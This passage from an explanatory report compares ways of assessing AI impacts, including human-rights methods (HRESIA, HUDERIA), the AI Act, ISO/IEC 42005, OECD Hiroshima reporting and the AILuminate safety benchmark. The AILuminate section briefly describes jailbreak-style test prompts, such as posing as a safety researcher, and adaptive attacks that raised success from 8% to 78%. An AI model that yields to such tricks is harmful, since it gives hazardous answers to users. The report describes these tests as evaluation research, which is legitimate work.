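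Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. They think better evidence could in principle settle who is vulnerable to a risk, but evidence alone wouldn't settle who is responsible for it, because responsibility depends partly on how one weighs direct and indirect causes. On severity, the experts differed most about how much probability to give to catastrophes, which often have no historical record.

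The severity scale contained value judgements. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Taken literally, that equates one death with $100,000. The experts were not asked to accept this equivalence, and the researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms might not match in severity. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already exceeded it. Under the old threshold, the same expected losses would have counted as catastrophic more often.

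The study is useful for deciding which risks deserve attention, but it doesn't test whether experts would agree about a single system. The experts rated broad types of risk, and only those they had relevant knowledge of. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues.

### Lessons from sustainability ratings

Finance has better data on this kind of disagreement, because several agencies rate the same companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and their ratings often differ. According to MIT Sloan, an early version of the main study found an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' ratings, where 1 would mean that the ratings moved together perfectly.

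*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) uses data from six agencies to explain why their ratings disagree. It sorts the agencies' indicators into common categories, then divides the disagreement into three parts. Scope is which attributes an agency includes, measurement is how it measures them, and weight is how much each counts. In the comparison of X and Y, leaving out missed fraud was a difference in scope, rating suspension 4 instead of 5 was a difference in measurement, and counting it twice was a difference in weight.

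The abstract of *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) attributes 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. The paper also reports a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores in particular categories. The psychiatrists' nearly identical scores for severity and likelihood may have a similar cause.

The method also works well for AI. If several assessors rated the same systems and published their individual scores, researchers could find out how much of the disagreement came from each source. The warning about measurement probably applies too. Agencies that agreed on the categories, and even on the weights, would still have disagreed a good deal about how companies performed. AI assessors who agree on privacy and fairness as categories should expect the same, especially because there are so many ways to measure fairness.

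The percentages don't carry over to AI assessments, because ESG agencies rate large numbers of companies with many indicators, while an AI assessment often covers one system and a few harms. A single weight can therefore matter much more. AI assessors may also rate a system by its worst harm or refuse to offset a violation of rights, and the effect of such rules could be much larger than 6%. Differences in measurement can also reflect different values. Two agencies that measure a company's treatment of workers differently may have different ideas of what good treatment is, just as the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care.

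Disagreement between ratings isn't always a reason to standardise them. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also found that existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise. Their warning applies to AI, where methods are newer and systems change quickly. But an investor can compare several ratings of the same company, while a person whose benefits have stopped usually has to accept the one assessment the agency chose.

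## Can human rights serve as the common benchmark?

Assessors who disagree about values might still agree to start from human rights, which most governments have accepted by treaty. In his 2018 article, Mantelero argued that a model built on charters of rights would be more precisely defined than a social or ethical assessment, and that people could apply it anywhere.

In his 2022 book he added that rights are clearer and more stable than ethical values, and that calling non-discrimination an ethical principle may make a legal duty look optional. Rights are set out in treaties and national laws, and courts have interpreted them for decades, so an assessor unsure what privacy requires can look up how judges have decided similar cases.

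Mantelero also warned against moving an ethical code from one field to another. American research boards applied the ethics of medicine to the social sciences, where they didn't always fit. A doctor must not harm a patient, but a welfare agency that detects fraud may legitimately harm the fraudster.

The argument works best for rights that courts have interpreted many times, such as privacy. But Mantelero himself found that courts and data protection authorities often weigh competing interests without explaining how, which weakens the argument even for these rights. His example is the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice simply called it "clear" that a search engine's economic interest couldn't alone justify a serious interference with someone's rights. Developers can't learn from such a judgment how to weigh interests in a new case.

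### How HRESIA works

Companies were already using human rights impact assessments for projects such as mines. Outside assessors interview managers, affected people and experts, sometimes over several months, and examine most of what a company does in a country. Mantelero cites one such assessment of the Bisha mine in Eritrea. He thought this was too much work for a single use of data, so HRESIA replaces most of the fieldwork with a questionnaire and an expert committee. For the hospital's triage tool, it might go like this:

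1. The hospital fills in the questionnaire to find out which rights the tool may affect. If the answers are straightforward, the hospital can assess and reduce the risks by itself.
2. In a harder case, it asks a committee with expertise in law, ethics, sociology and emergency medicine. The committee interprets the rights in the local context, balances them where they conflict and suggests safeguards.
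3. The questionnaire or the committee may show that the hospital should consult the people affected. If speaking up could endanger some of them, such as migrants without papers, an organisation that works with them can take part instead.
4. The hospital publishes the results, apart from legitimate secrets, and repeats the assessment as the tool changes.

HRESIA uses the same three layers of values as the Council of Europe's 2017 guidelines. For the triage tool, the charters supply the rights to life, privacy and equal treatment. The community's values influence how assessors interpret these rights, for instance whether equal treatment obliges a hospital to provide an interpreter at night. The committee then works out what the tool itself needs, and might require a nurse to check every low ranking based on a translated answer.

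The committee's members may come from inside or outside the organisation, as long as they are independent. They have little power, since the organisation can ignore their opinion, as Axon did with its ethics board. The organisation can also cite a favourable opinion in its own defence. Mantelero suggested that people whose data a system uses could ask the data protection authority to scrutinise a committee that does poor work. In his report for the Council of Europe, he wrote that such committees could matter even more in fields like predictive policing, where it is hard to be transparent or to involve the public.

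He had originally wanted a compulsory assessment, but companies considered it too burdensome, so he made HRESIA voluntary. He described it as "not a standard but a self-assessment tool" in response to the criticism that it would be paternalistic. Leaving organisations free to ignore the results makes HRESIA easier to adopt but weaker as a common standard. The 2018 article didn't include the questions, so at that stage two hospitals could have shared the charters and the general procedure but not a questionnaire.

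### Scoring an AI doll

Mantelero's 2022 book turned the human rights part of HRESIA into a scoring method. Assessors rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, a scale with no midpoint for undecided assessors to choose.

1. They rate the probability of harm and the exposure, meaning how many people are at risk, and combine them into a likelihood.
2. They rate the gravity of the harm and the effort it would take to overcome or reverse it, and combine these into a severity.
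3. A table converts likelihood and severity into an overall impact on that right.
4. They consider whether the law excludes the risk, for example because a competing interest prevails, and what safeguards could reduce it. Then they score again.

One of the book's cases is Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll that Mattel no longer sells. It recorded what children told it and chose its replies from more than 8,000 prepared lines. Mantelero imagined how the manufacturer could have assessed the doll at the design stage.

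For privacy, he rated the probability as high, because children talked to the doll largely unsupervised, and the exposure as very high, because every user was at risk. Together, these made the likelihood very high. He rated the gravity as high, because young children might reveal sensitive things, but the effort as medium, because parents could supervise and delete recordings. That made the severity medium and the overall impact high. He then added safeguards, such as leaving the AI functions off until a parent activates them and not using conversations for marketing. These reduced the likelihood to low and the overall impact to medium.

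| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact | Impact after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Very high | Medium | High | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Designers following the ratings would have dealt with privacy first. Mantelero notes that this fits the doll's history, since parents worried most about personal data and hacking. But he knew the history when he chose the ratings, so the match doesn't test the method.

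The rating for freedom of thought depends heavily on values. One of the doll's lines was "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Mantelero rated the gravity as low because the cultural questions in the doll's script were not particularly controversial. A parent who dislikes gender stereotypes might well rate it higher. They would disagree about the score even though both were using freedom of thought as the benchmark.

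Mantelero accepts that the ratings are expert judgements based on case law and the literature, and that they can only place a risk within a range. He expects them to provide comparable evidence, especially for choosing between designs. That seems reasonable when one team rates both designs. But he rated the doll himself, so the case can't show whether two teams would give the same ratings.

### HUDERIA and the Framework Convention

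The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, developed its HUDERIA guide along similar lines, but added democracy and the rule of law to the benchmark. At the hospital, the guide's four elements might look like this:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA, it answers structured questions about the emergency department, the tool's design and the way nurses will use it. The answers help it map the possible harms and decide how much further assessment and control the tool needs.
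2. It consults the people the tool may affect, including patients who need an interpreter.
3. It assesses each harm in detail. The longer waits affect a fairly small group, but its members are already vulnerable, and nobody can reverse a death.
4. It draws up a plan to remove or reduce the harms. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool* gives the example of a biased recruitment system, where the plan might include adjusting the algorithm or adding human checks.

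The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the general method as non-binding guidance on 28 November 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of Europe’s Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology*, 2024). It adopted the detailed COBRA questions a year later (Council of Europe, *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting*, 2025). In February 2026, the Council of Europe announced in *HUDERIA Model* that its Committee of Ministers had approved the questions, but the formal decision records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them.

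The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a later meeting where participants were still discussing further components and an online tool. A hospital that wants to use HUDERIA therefore gets the most detailed help with the first step, and less detailed help with the later scoring, where assessors are most likely to disagree.

HUDERIA supports the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that requires its parties to have a framework for managing the risks and impacts of AI but doesn't require them to use HUDERIA. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to the legal journal eucrim. It enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe.

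In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The treaty still needed four more ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

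The treaty also lets its parties choose how to address private companies. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act. A private vendor could therefore face different duties in Norway and Ukraine under the same treaty.

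### Article 27 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes a rights assessment compulsory for some users of high-risk systems. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services. It also covers organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks for life and health insurance. The Act lists emergency triage among the high-risk uses, so a public hospital in the EU would need an assessment before first using the tool. The hospital has to describe:

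1. the procedures in which it will use the tool
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the kinds of people and groups the tool is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of information from the vendor
5. how people will oversee the tool
6. what the hospital will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The hospital must then send the results to a market surveillance authority on a form that the EU's AI Office designs. It can rely on a suitable earlier assessment, including one by the vendor, and it doesn't have to repeat what its data protection assessment already covers. The hospital must update any answer that becomes outdated.

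Article 27 is stronger than HRESIA because the assessment is compulsory and a public authority receives it. But it leaves more of the assessment to the hospital than Mantelero's scoring method does. It has no scale for severity or likelihood, no aggregation rule and no threshold above which the hospital must reject the tool. It requires neither an expert committee nor consultation with affected groups, though the Act encourages consultation. A hospital could describe the longer waits accurately, explain how patients can complain, and still start using the tool.

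The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it and most other duties for high-risk uses of this kind. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the new date is 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The EU has therefore ratified a treaty that it plans to apply to companies partly through duties that don't yet bind them. The delay also means that there are no compulsory assessments to compare yet.

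### Sharing rights without sharing reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls offered an explanation of how people with such different values can agree on rights. He asked how a democracy could be stable when its citizens hold religious and philosophical views that contradict each other. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same political principles, each for reasons that come from their own view.

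People can agree for different reasons that a hospital must not treat patients worse because of their language. A Christian might accept this rule because God values everyone equally, a Kantian because every person has dignity, and a utilitarian because people who expect bad treatment stay away until they are very ill. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Because each group has its own moral reasons for the rule, it should still support the rule when it gains power.

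Rawls was writing about a single democratic society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his account of international justice, he proposed a list of human rights for all societies that was much shorter than the set liberal democracies protect. It included life, freedom from slavery and the equal treatment of similar cases. His work therefore supports a common benchmark within Europe better than a worldwide one that goes beyond these basic rights.

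In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that judges can often agree on the result of a particular case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on a general theory. A HRESIA committee could work the same way. Its members might all want a nurse to check low rankings based on translated answers, one because it could save lives and another because of the duty to treat patients equally.

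Sunstein also recognised that people may agree on an abstract principle but not on what it requires. Rights charters often produce this kind of agreement, so signing one doesn't settle how long a patient may wait. Decisions about particular systems would be more useful to an assessor, if somebody publishes them. The hospital could then ask whether its case resembles one an earlier committee decided, without first settling what equality means.

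### Where assessors could still disagree

Even with human rights as the benchmark, assessors must still weigh competing interests. Most rights have limits, and privacy can conflict with safety or fraud prevention. Mantelero's scoring method can hide this balancing because an assessor may exclude a risk when a competing legal interest prevails. The most important decision may therefore be made before any scores are calculated. For example, one lawyer for the welfare agency might conclude that preventing fraud justifies Design Y's large file of personal data and exclude the privacy risk, while another might rate the same risk as very high.

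Defenders of rights can reply that judges follow rules when they balance rights. A government that interferes with privacy must have a legitimate aim, and the interference must be necessary and proportionate. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing. These rules can also improve a decision. An assessor who asks whether Y's file is necessary may find that officials could check suspicious claims with much less data. That would give the agency a third design, which it would never have found by adding up the scores for X and Y. Two assessors might still disagree about what is proportionate, but each would have to give reasons that the other could challenge.

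The European Court of Human Rights also gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", some freedom to decide how to protect a right. In *Handyside* (1976), it accepted an English ban on a schoolbook that circulated freely in much of Europe, reasoning that European countries had no uniform conception of morals. Two countries can therefore assess the same restriction differently and both comply with the European Convention on Human Rights.

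The margin of appreciation has limits, and it tends to shrink when countries' practices converge. In *S. and Marper* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom needed proper limits on keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people suspected but not convicted of crimes. The Court took into account that other European countries were more restrained. This supports using human rights as a common benchmark within Europe, where one court can tell governments when they have gone too far. Asia has no regional human rights court, so assessors there have less shared case law to rely on.

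Mantelero himself raised the harder problem of harms to groups. Discrimination law developed to protect people from unfair treatment based on characteristics such as race, sex or religion, but software can group people by almost anything. One of his examples is the American insurer Progressive, which put monitoring devices in customers' cars and counted late-night driving against them. This may have penalised people on low incomes, who are more likely to work night shifts. People in such a group usually don't know who else is in it, or even that it exists, so they can't easily complain together.

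Sometimes it is hard to identify anyone whose rights a system has violated. Boston used a smartphone app called Street Bump to detect potholes, but fewer poor and elderly residents had smartphones, so the app could miss the potholes on their streets. The city noticed and corrected for this, but a less careful city might have repaired richer areas first without intending to discriminate.

HRESIA deals with such cases through the community's values, the committee and public participation, and HUDERIA's attention to democracy should also help. Mantelero's 2022 book discusses Quayside, a district of Toronto where a subsidiary of Google's parent company planned to run many services with sensors and data. Each service might have passed an assessment of its effects on individuals, but together they would have given a private company a large role in governing the area. An assessor can take that into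 account by considering the whole project, but the judgement then depends less on the charters and more on the community's own values. The benchmark is therefore least shared for harms that affect whole communities.

Scoring rights also risks treating violations as something to trade off. If assessors average the results, a low risk to safety can offset a high risk to privacy, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights rejects such offsetting. Mantelero's method mostly avoids this by showing each right separately on a chart, which designers use to decide what to fix first. He considers an average imprecise because it weights every right equally, although he expects that legislators may want one overall rating.

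Keeping the rights separate doesn't determine how much risk to accept for each one. The doll's privacy risk was still medium after all the safeguards, and the method has no threshold for deciding whether Mattel should sell it. An assessor could add a rule that the risk to any right must not be rated above medium. That would fit a rights benchmark better than a limit on total risk, but someone would still have to justify choosing medium.

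A trade-off between people is also possible, because the number of people at risk affects the likelihood rating. If 3% of the hospital's patients need an interpreter, an assessor who considers all patients might rate the exposure as low, which would make the longer waits seem less important. Human rights are supposed to protect minorities from being discounted in this way. The assessor could instead count only patients who need an interpreter, nearly all of whom are at risk, and rate the exposure as very high. Mantelero counted the doll's users and not all children, which suggests that he would allow this, but his method doesn't specify which group the hospital should count.

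## Can voluntary technical standards supply a common procedure?

Standards organisations could settle details such as which patients to count. They already do this in many other fields, so that two laboratories test the strength of a cable in the same way. Their main AI standards, however, list what an organisation should examine and record, but let it choose its own scales and thresholds. These standards can therefore supply most of a common procedure, but they do not make the results comparable.

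### Requirements and guidance

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies take part in the committee, comment on drafts and vote. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42005, went through this process. The ballot on the final draft ran from 19 February to 16 April 2025, and the standard came out in May. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) is an identical national edition.

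All such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they differ in how firmly they are worded. Requirements use the word "shall", and an auditor can check whether a company meets them, while guidance uses "should". ISO/IEC 42005 contains only guidance, so companies don't get certificates for following it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The system must include risk and impact assessments. A certificate shows a hospital that the triage vendor has such a system, but not that anyone outside the company has judged the tool safe, or that patients who need an interpreter wait no longer than others.

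The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a free alternative, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Its four functions are to govern an organisation's AI work, map the setting and possible harms, measure the risks and manage them. The framework divides these functions into 72 outcomes but doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that both this framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are mainly for organisations' internal use.

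### An assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005 is the closest of these documents to a complete assessment model. If the hospital used it for the triage tool, the work might go like this:

1. The hospital writes down its process, including who is responsible, who approves the result and how the assessment fits with others, such as the one for data protection. It may start with a short screening to decide whether the tool needs a full assessment.
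2. It describes the tool's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, the data and their quality, the algorithms and models, and the places and languages in which the tool will work.
3. It identifies the people affected. An "interested party" is anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or "perceive itself to be affected". That includes a patient who stays at home out of distrust of the tool.
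4. It lists benefits and harms under eight headings: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability, and environmental impact. It also considers what happens if the tool fails or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way.
5. It evaluates how large and how likely each impact is, and decides what to do about the harms.
6. It records the results, monitors the tool and considers a new assessment when the data, the users or the law change.

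The list is thorough, but the hospital sets its own impact scales and its own thresholds for uses that need extra scrutiny. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a guide by the law firm CMS, organisations should base these thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. These considerations could easily lead to different thresholds.

If the hospital wants to assess only high-risk systems, it also defines "high-risk" itself. The final draft allows the process to vary with an organisation's appetite for risk, with culture and values, and with the "competitive landscape". A vendor could therefore cite its competitors to justify a lighter assessment and still follow the guidance.

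The draft is also vague about who should help with the assessment. Its examples are mostly people inside the organisation, such as researchers, sales staff and lawyers, along with labour representatives. CMS considers consulting users and vulnerable groups part of good practice under the standard, but the standard contains no requirements, so an organisation could skip this consultation without breaching it.

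### What gets lost in a crosswalk

An organisation that has followed one framework doesn't want to start again with another. A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of two frameworks so that work done for one can count towards the other, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes. NIST publishes a list of crosswalks.

One outcome in the NIST framework, Govern 1.7, is that an organisation has procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and without increasing risks. If the hospital retires the triage tool after five years, nurses who joined in the meantime may never have ranked patients without it, and the vendor may still hold old records. The table shows what someone looking for an equivalent of Govern 1.7 would find in three crosswalks.

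| Other framework | Matching part | What the match loses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | One heading, "AI system operation and monitoring" | The heading is about a system in use, not its retirement |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Three clauses for the whole of Govern 1: the general process, recording and reporting, and monitoring and review | Govern 1.7 has no match of its own |
| AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework | Entries under nine headings for the whole of Govern 1, from transparency to fairness | A reader can't tell which entry, if any, covers retirement |

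Under the NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital could satisfy Govern 1.7 with five years of monitoring logs and still have no plan for working without the tool once it is switched off. The NIST crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42005 and to AI Verify (NIST, 2023) lose more of the detail because they match only broad categories. Both ISO crosswalks also use drafts of the standards instead of the published texts.

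A match doesn't show that two frameworks are equally strict either. NIST's *Crosswalk of Concepts*, which compares the American framework with Japan's guidelines for business, uses "No differences noted" to mean that the reviewers identified no major conceptual difference. It states that the phrase "does not imply that no differences are present".

Crosswalks are still useful. They save a small vendor from describing its data three times, and they help a reader find the passages to compare, though the reader still has to do the comparison.

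### Sixty reports from the Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, tried to get AI companies to describe their risk management in a common format. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. The framework has 39 questions in seven sections, covering topics from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content.

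By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. About 16 organisations reported in both years. They range from OpenAI and Microsoft to a preparatory school in South Korea. The Paris transport operator joined in 2026. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged in May to use a new version of the framework. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among them, but none of the three had a 2026 report on the list.

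Evidence from the first round of reports doesn't support the OECD's (2026) claim, made when it launched the new version, that participants "provide comparable information on their AI practices". *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports and drew on a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight companies wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as users, while the rest took mixed or other approaches.

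The answers were also hard to check. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and often didn't separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. But they also found that the loose format allowed very different organisations to take part. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected.

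The new version of the OECD questionnaire has separate questions for developers and users of AI, which should help. But Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?* that it still has no questions about which risks a company faces or which measure addresses each risk. The OECD doesn't verify the answers.

Companies left to choose which risks to mention may leave out the most serious ones. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. The sample excludes developers not listed on a stock exchange, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, a standard with a fixed list of risks would at least make it easy to see which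 ones a company hadn't mentioned.

### AILuminate: a test with fixed grades

AILuminate takes the opposite approach to ISO/IEC 42005 and fixes nearly everything. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs standard tests for AI, developed it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation to measure how often a general-purpose chatbot gives hazardous answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how version 1.0 works:

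1. The testers send the chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, hate, indiscriminate weapons, breaches of privacy and unqualified expert advice. Some prompts ask for something harmful outright. Others use a simple trick, such as claiming to come from a safety researcher.
2. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the written rules for the hazards. People check a small share of the judgements.
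3. The score is the percentage of answers that break the rules.
4. The testers divide this score by that of a reference system. To get the reference score, they find the two best performers among fairly small models with open weights, and take the worse of their two scores.
5. The ratio determines the grade, except that the top grade requires a score of at most 0.1%.

Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 1.5% of its answers, or 180 out of 12,000. The grades would then work out as follows:

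| Grade | Ratio to the reference | Answers that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Doesn't apply | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 | 13 to 90 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 91 to 269 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | 270 to 539 |
| Poor | 3 or more | 540 or more |

A chatbot with 240 bad answers would score 2%, and its ratio of 1.33 would give it a grade of Good. If better small models later brought the reference down to 0.6%, the same chatbot's ratio would be 3.3 and its grade Poor. The grades are therefore better for comparing chatbots at one time than across years. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, so that expectations rise as the technology improves.

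Two buyers who look up the same chatbot will see the same grade, and they can compare it with a competing chatbot's. None of the procedures above can offer that. But the judging models make mistakes, mostly by marking safe answers as unsafe, and the margin of error can span more than one grade.

The test also covers only a narrow range of risks. It uses single questions and answers rather than long conversations, leaves out bias and environmental impact, and doesn't simulate expert attackers. In a related study, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

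The test's fixed rules also build in some value judgements. The overall grade counts every bad answer equally, so instructions for making nerve gas count as much as tax advice without a disclaimer, though the grades for single hazards would show the difference. In the category for expert advice, the judges check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy. A chatbot could tell someone with chest pain to wait until Monday and still pass if it also suggested seeing a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues say the list of hazards is for classifying content, not for assessing the risk of actual harm, so a hospital that bought a triage chatbot because of its grade would be misusing the test.

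### Does a common procedure only look like agreement?

A shared procedure can mislead people who assume that the results are comparable. Suppose two vendors offer triage tools to the hospital, and both report severity on a scale from 1 to 5 "in accordance with ISO/IEC 42005". The first vendor gives a 5 to any harm that could kill a patient. The second gives a 4 to harms that could kill one patient and a 5 to harms that could kill several. If both tools might rank a heart attack too low, the first vendor rates the severity of that error as 5 and the second rates it as 4. The hospital may conclude that the second tool is safer, though it might have been more suspicious of the numbers without a shared standard.

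The best reply is that the standard also requires vendors to record what they did. A hospital that gets both scales can then see why the numbers differ and correct for it. This works only if the vendors share their records, but the final draft advises organisations to share documentation of their process "where appropriate".

A more optimistic reply is that comparable results often come later, as in Saeri and colleagues' example of climate reporting. Companies first disclosed their emissions in inconsistent ways, then a task force recommended a common format in 2017, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But companies that disagreed about formats could still all count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and there is no equivalent unit for an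 unfair wait or a loss of privacy.

Independent assessors could help even without such a unit. Kim and colleagues designed a process in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to affected communities and rate a system against a written list of good practices. They expect a standard process to make systems easier to compare. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and found specific problems in both. They also interviewed six experts about the process. But the research team carried out both trials itself, so the trials don't show whether two independent teams would give the same system the same rating.

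### Who decides the values in a standard?

Technical committees sometimes settle questions of value with little public involvement. Members of the public can comment on an ISO standard through their national body, but few patients are likely to know this. ISO/IEC 42005, which is 39 pages long, costs 181 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). The MLCommons working group was open to anyone, but its members were mainly researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it held no public comment period and that its rules follow American cultural norms.

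The choice of headings in ISO/IEC 42005 suggests that this matters. The eight headings don't include freedom, dignity or democracy, which Rudschies and colleagues found much more often in public bodies' guidelines than in companies'. The standard also defines "sensitive use", a term Microsoft had used in its own template in 2022. This doesn't prove that companies dominated the committee. An assessor can add values to the list, but a hospital that is short of time will probably use only the eight headings provided.

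ISO/IEC 42005 leaves the scales and thresholds to its users, so it decides few questions of value. This makes the lack of public participation less serious, but it also means that the standard can't produce comparable ratings. If a committee did fix how many minutes of extra waiting count as a 3, patients would have a much stronger claim to a seat on it. A committee that fixes more of the method to make ratings comparable therefore makes the lack of public participation harder to defend.

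### Should there be one standard or several?

Sectors differ, which is one reason to keep several standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a general AI standard can't set performance thresholds that make sense for every sector. Records that are adequate for a shop's chatbot would be useless to the police in a forensic audit. The paper proposes a shared base of methods and terms, with a separate profile for each sector. A profile for clinical software would add its own measures and thresholds, in line with how health authorities already assess technology. Such a profile would suit the triage tool. European standards bodies are also writing standards to support the AI Act, and IEEE 7000 remains available to teams that want to start from their own stakeholders' values.

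Having several standards also allows people to experiment. PRISM Eval found that tricks that worked against one model often failed against another, so a fixed set of prompts may be a poor measure of resistance to attack. If governments required a single fixed test, they might lock in that weakness, as Berg, Jay and colleagues feared for ESG ratings.

Culture is a further reason, because a test written only in American English might never include an insult that depends on caste. The main suppliers of prompts for AILuminate's planned Hindi version used machine translation and had only a lay understanding of Indian culture, so MLCommons also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

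When several standards are available, a developer can choose the most lenient, a form of the "ethics shopping" that worried the European Group on Ethics. The triage vendor might report a good AILuminate grade and skip an assessment that would have revealed the unequal waits. A single standard would prevent this only if it fixed the important choices. Under ISO/IEC 42005 alone, the vendor could still be lenient with itself by defining "high-risk" narrowly.

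The hospital could choose the standard instead of leaving the choice to vendors. It could require every bidder to follow ISO/IEC 42005, use the hospital's own severity scale, and report waiting times for patients who need an interpreter, which would make the bids fairly comparable. But a vendor that sells to 50 hospitals might have to score its tool on 50 different scales, unless the hospitals first agreed on one.

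## Does legislation create a common assessment?

A legislature could replace the 50 scales the vendor faces with a single one, but the main AI laws don't go that far. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into fixed risk classes and requires companies that sell the riskier systems to follow a set procedure. California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them. Both kinds of law make assessments more alike, but companies still decide how much risk is acceptable.

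Mantelero's 2022 book describes three ways to base AI law on human rights. Governments can agree on key principles, which suits a treaty between countries with very different laws. They can require organisations to assess and manage the risks to people's rights, as the Council of Europe prefers. Or they can regulate AI much as they regulate toys and machinery, with fixed classes of risk and a check that each product meets the requirements, as the EU does. The American laws came later and fit none of these approaches well, because they mainly regulate what a developer discloses about its own assessments.

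Principles alone leave an assessor to decide nearly everything, so it matters whether a country turns them into rules. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for comparing countries on 38 indicators. Impact assessment is one of 17 policy topics, and each topic's score combines a country's policy frameworks with its government's initiatives. Other indicators include the affordability of devices and the share of low-carbon energy. A country could therefore do well overall without requiring anyone to assess an AI system, so its impact assessment score is a better guide to such requirements than its overall ranking.

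### Fixed classes of risk in the European Union

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

| Class | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Emergency triage | The provider must manage risks and meet other requirements before selling it |
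| Transparency risk | A customer service chatbot | People must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or no risk | A spam filter | No specific duties |

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that depend on what the models can do.

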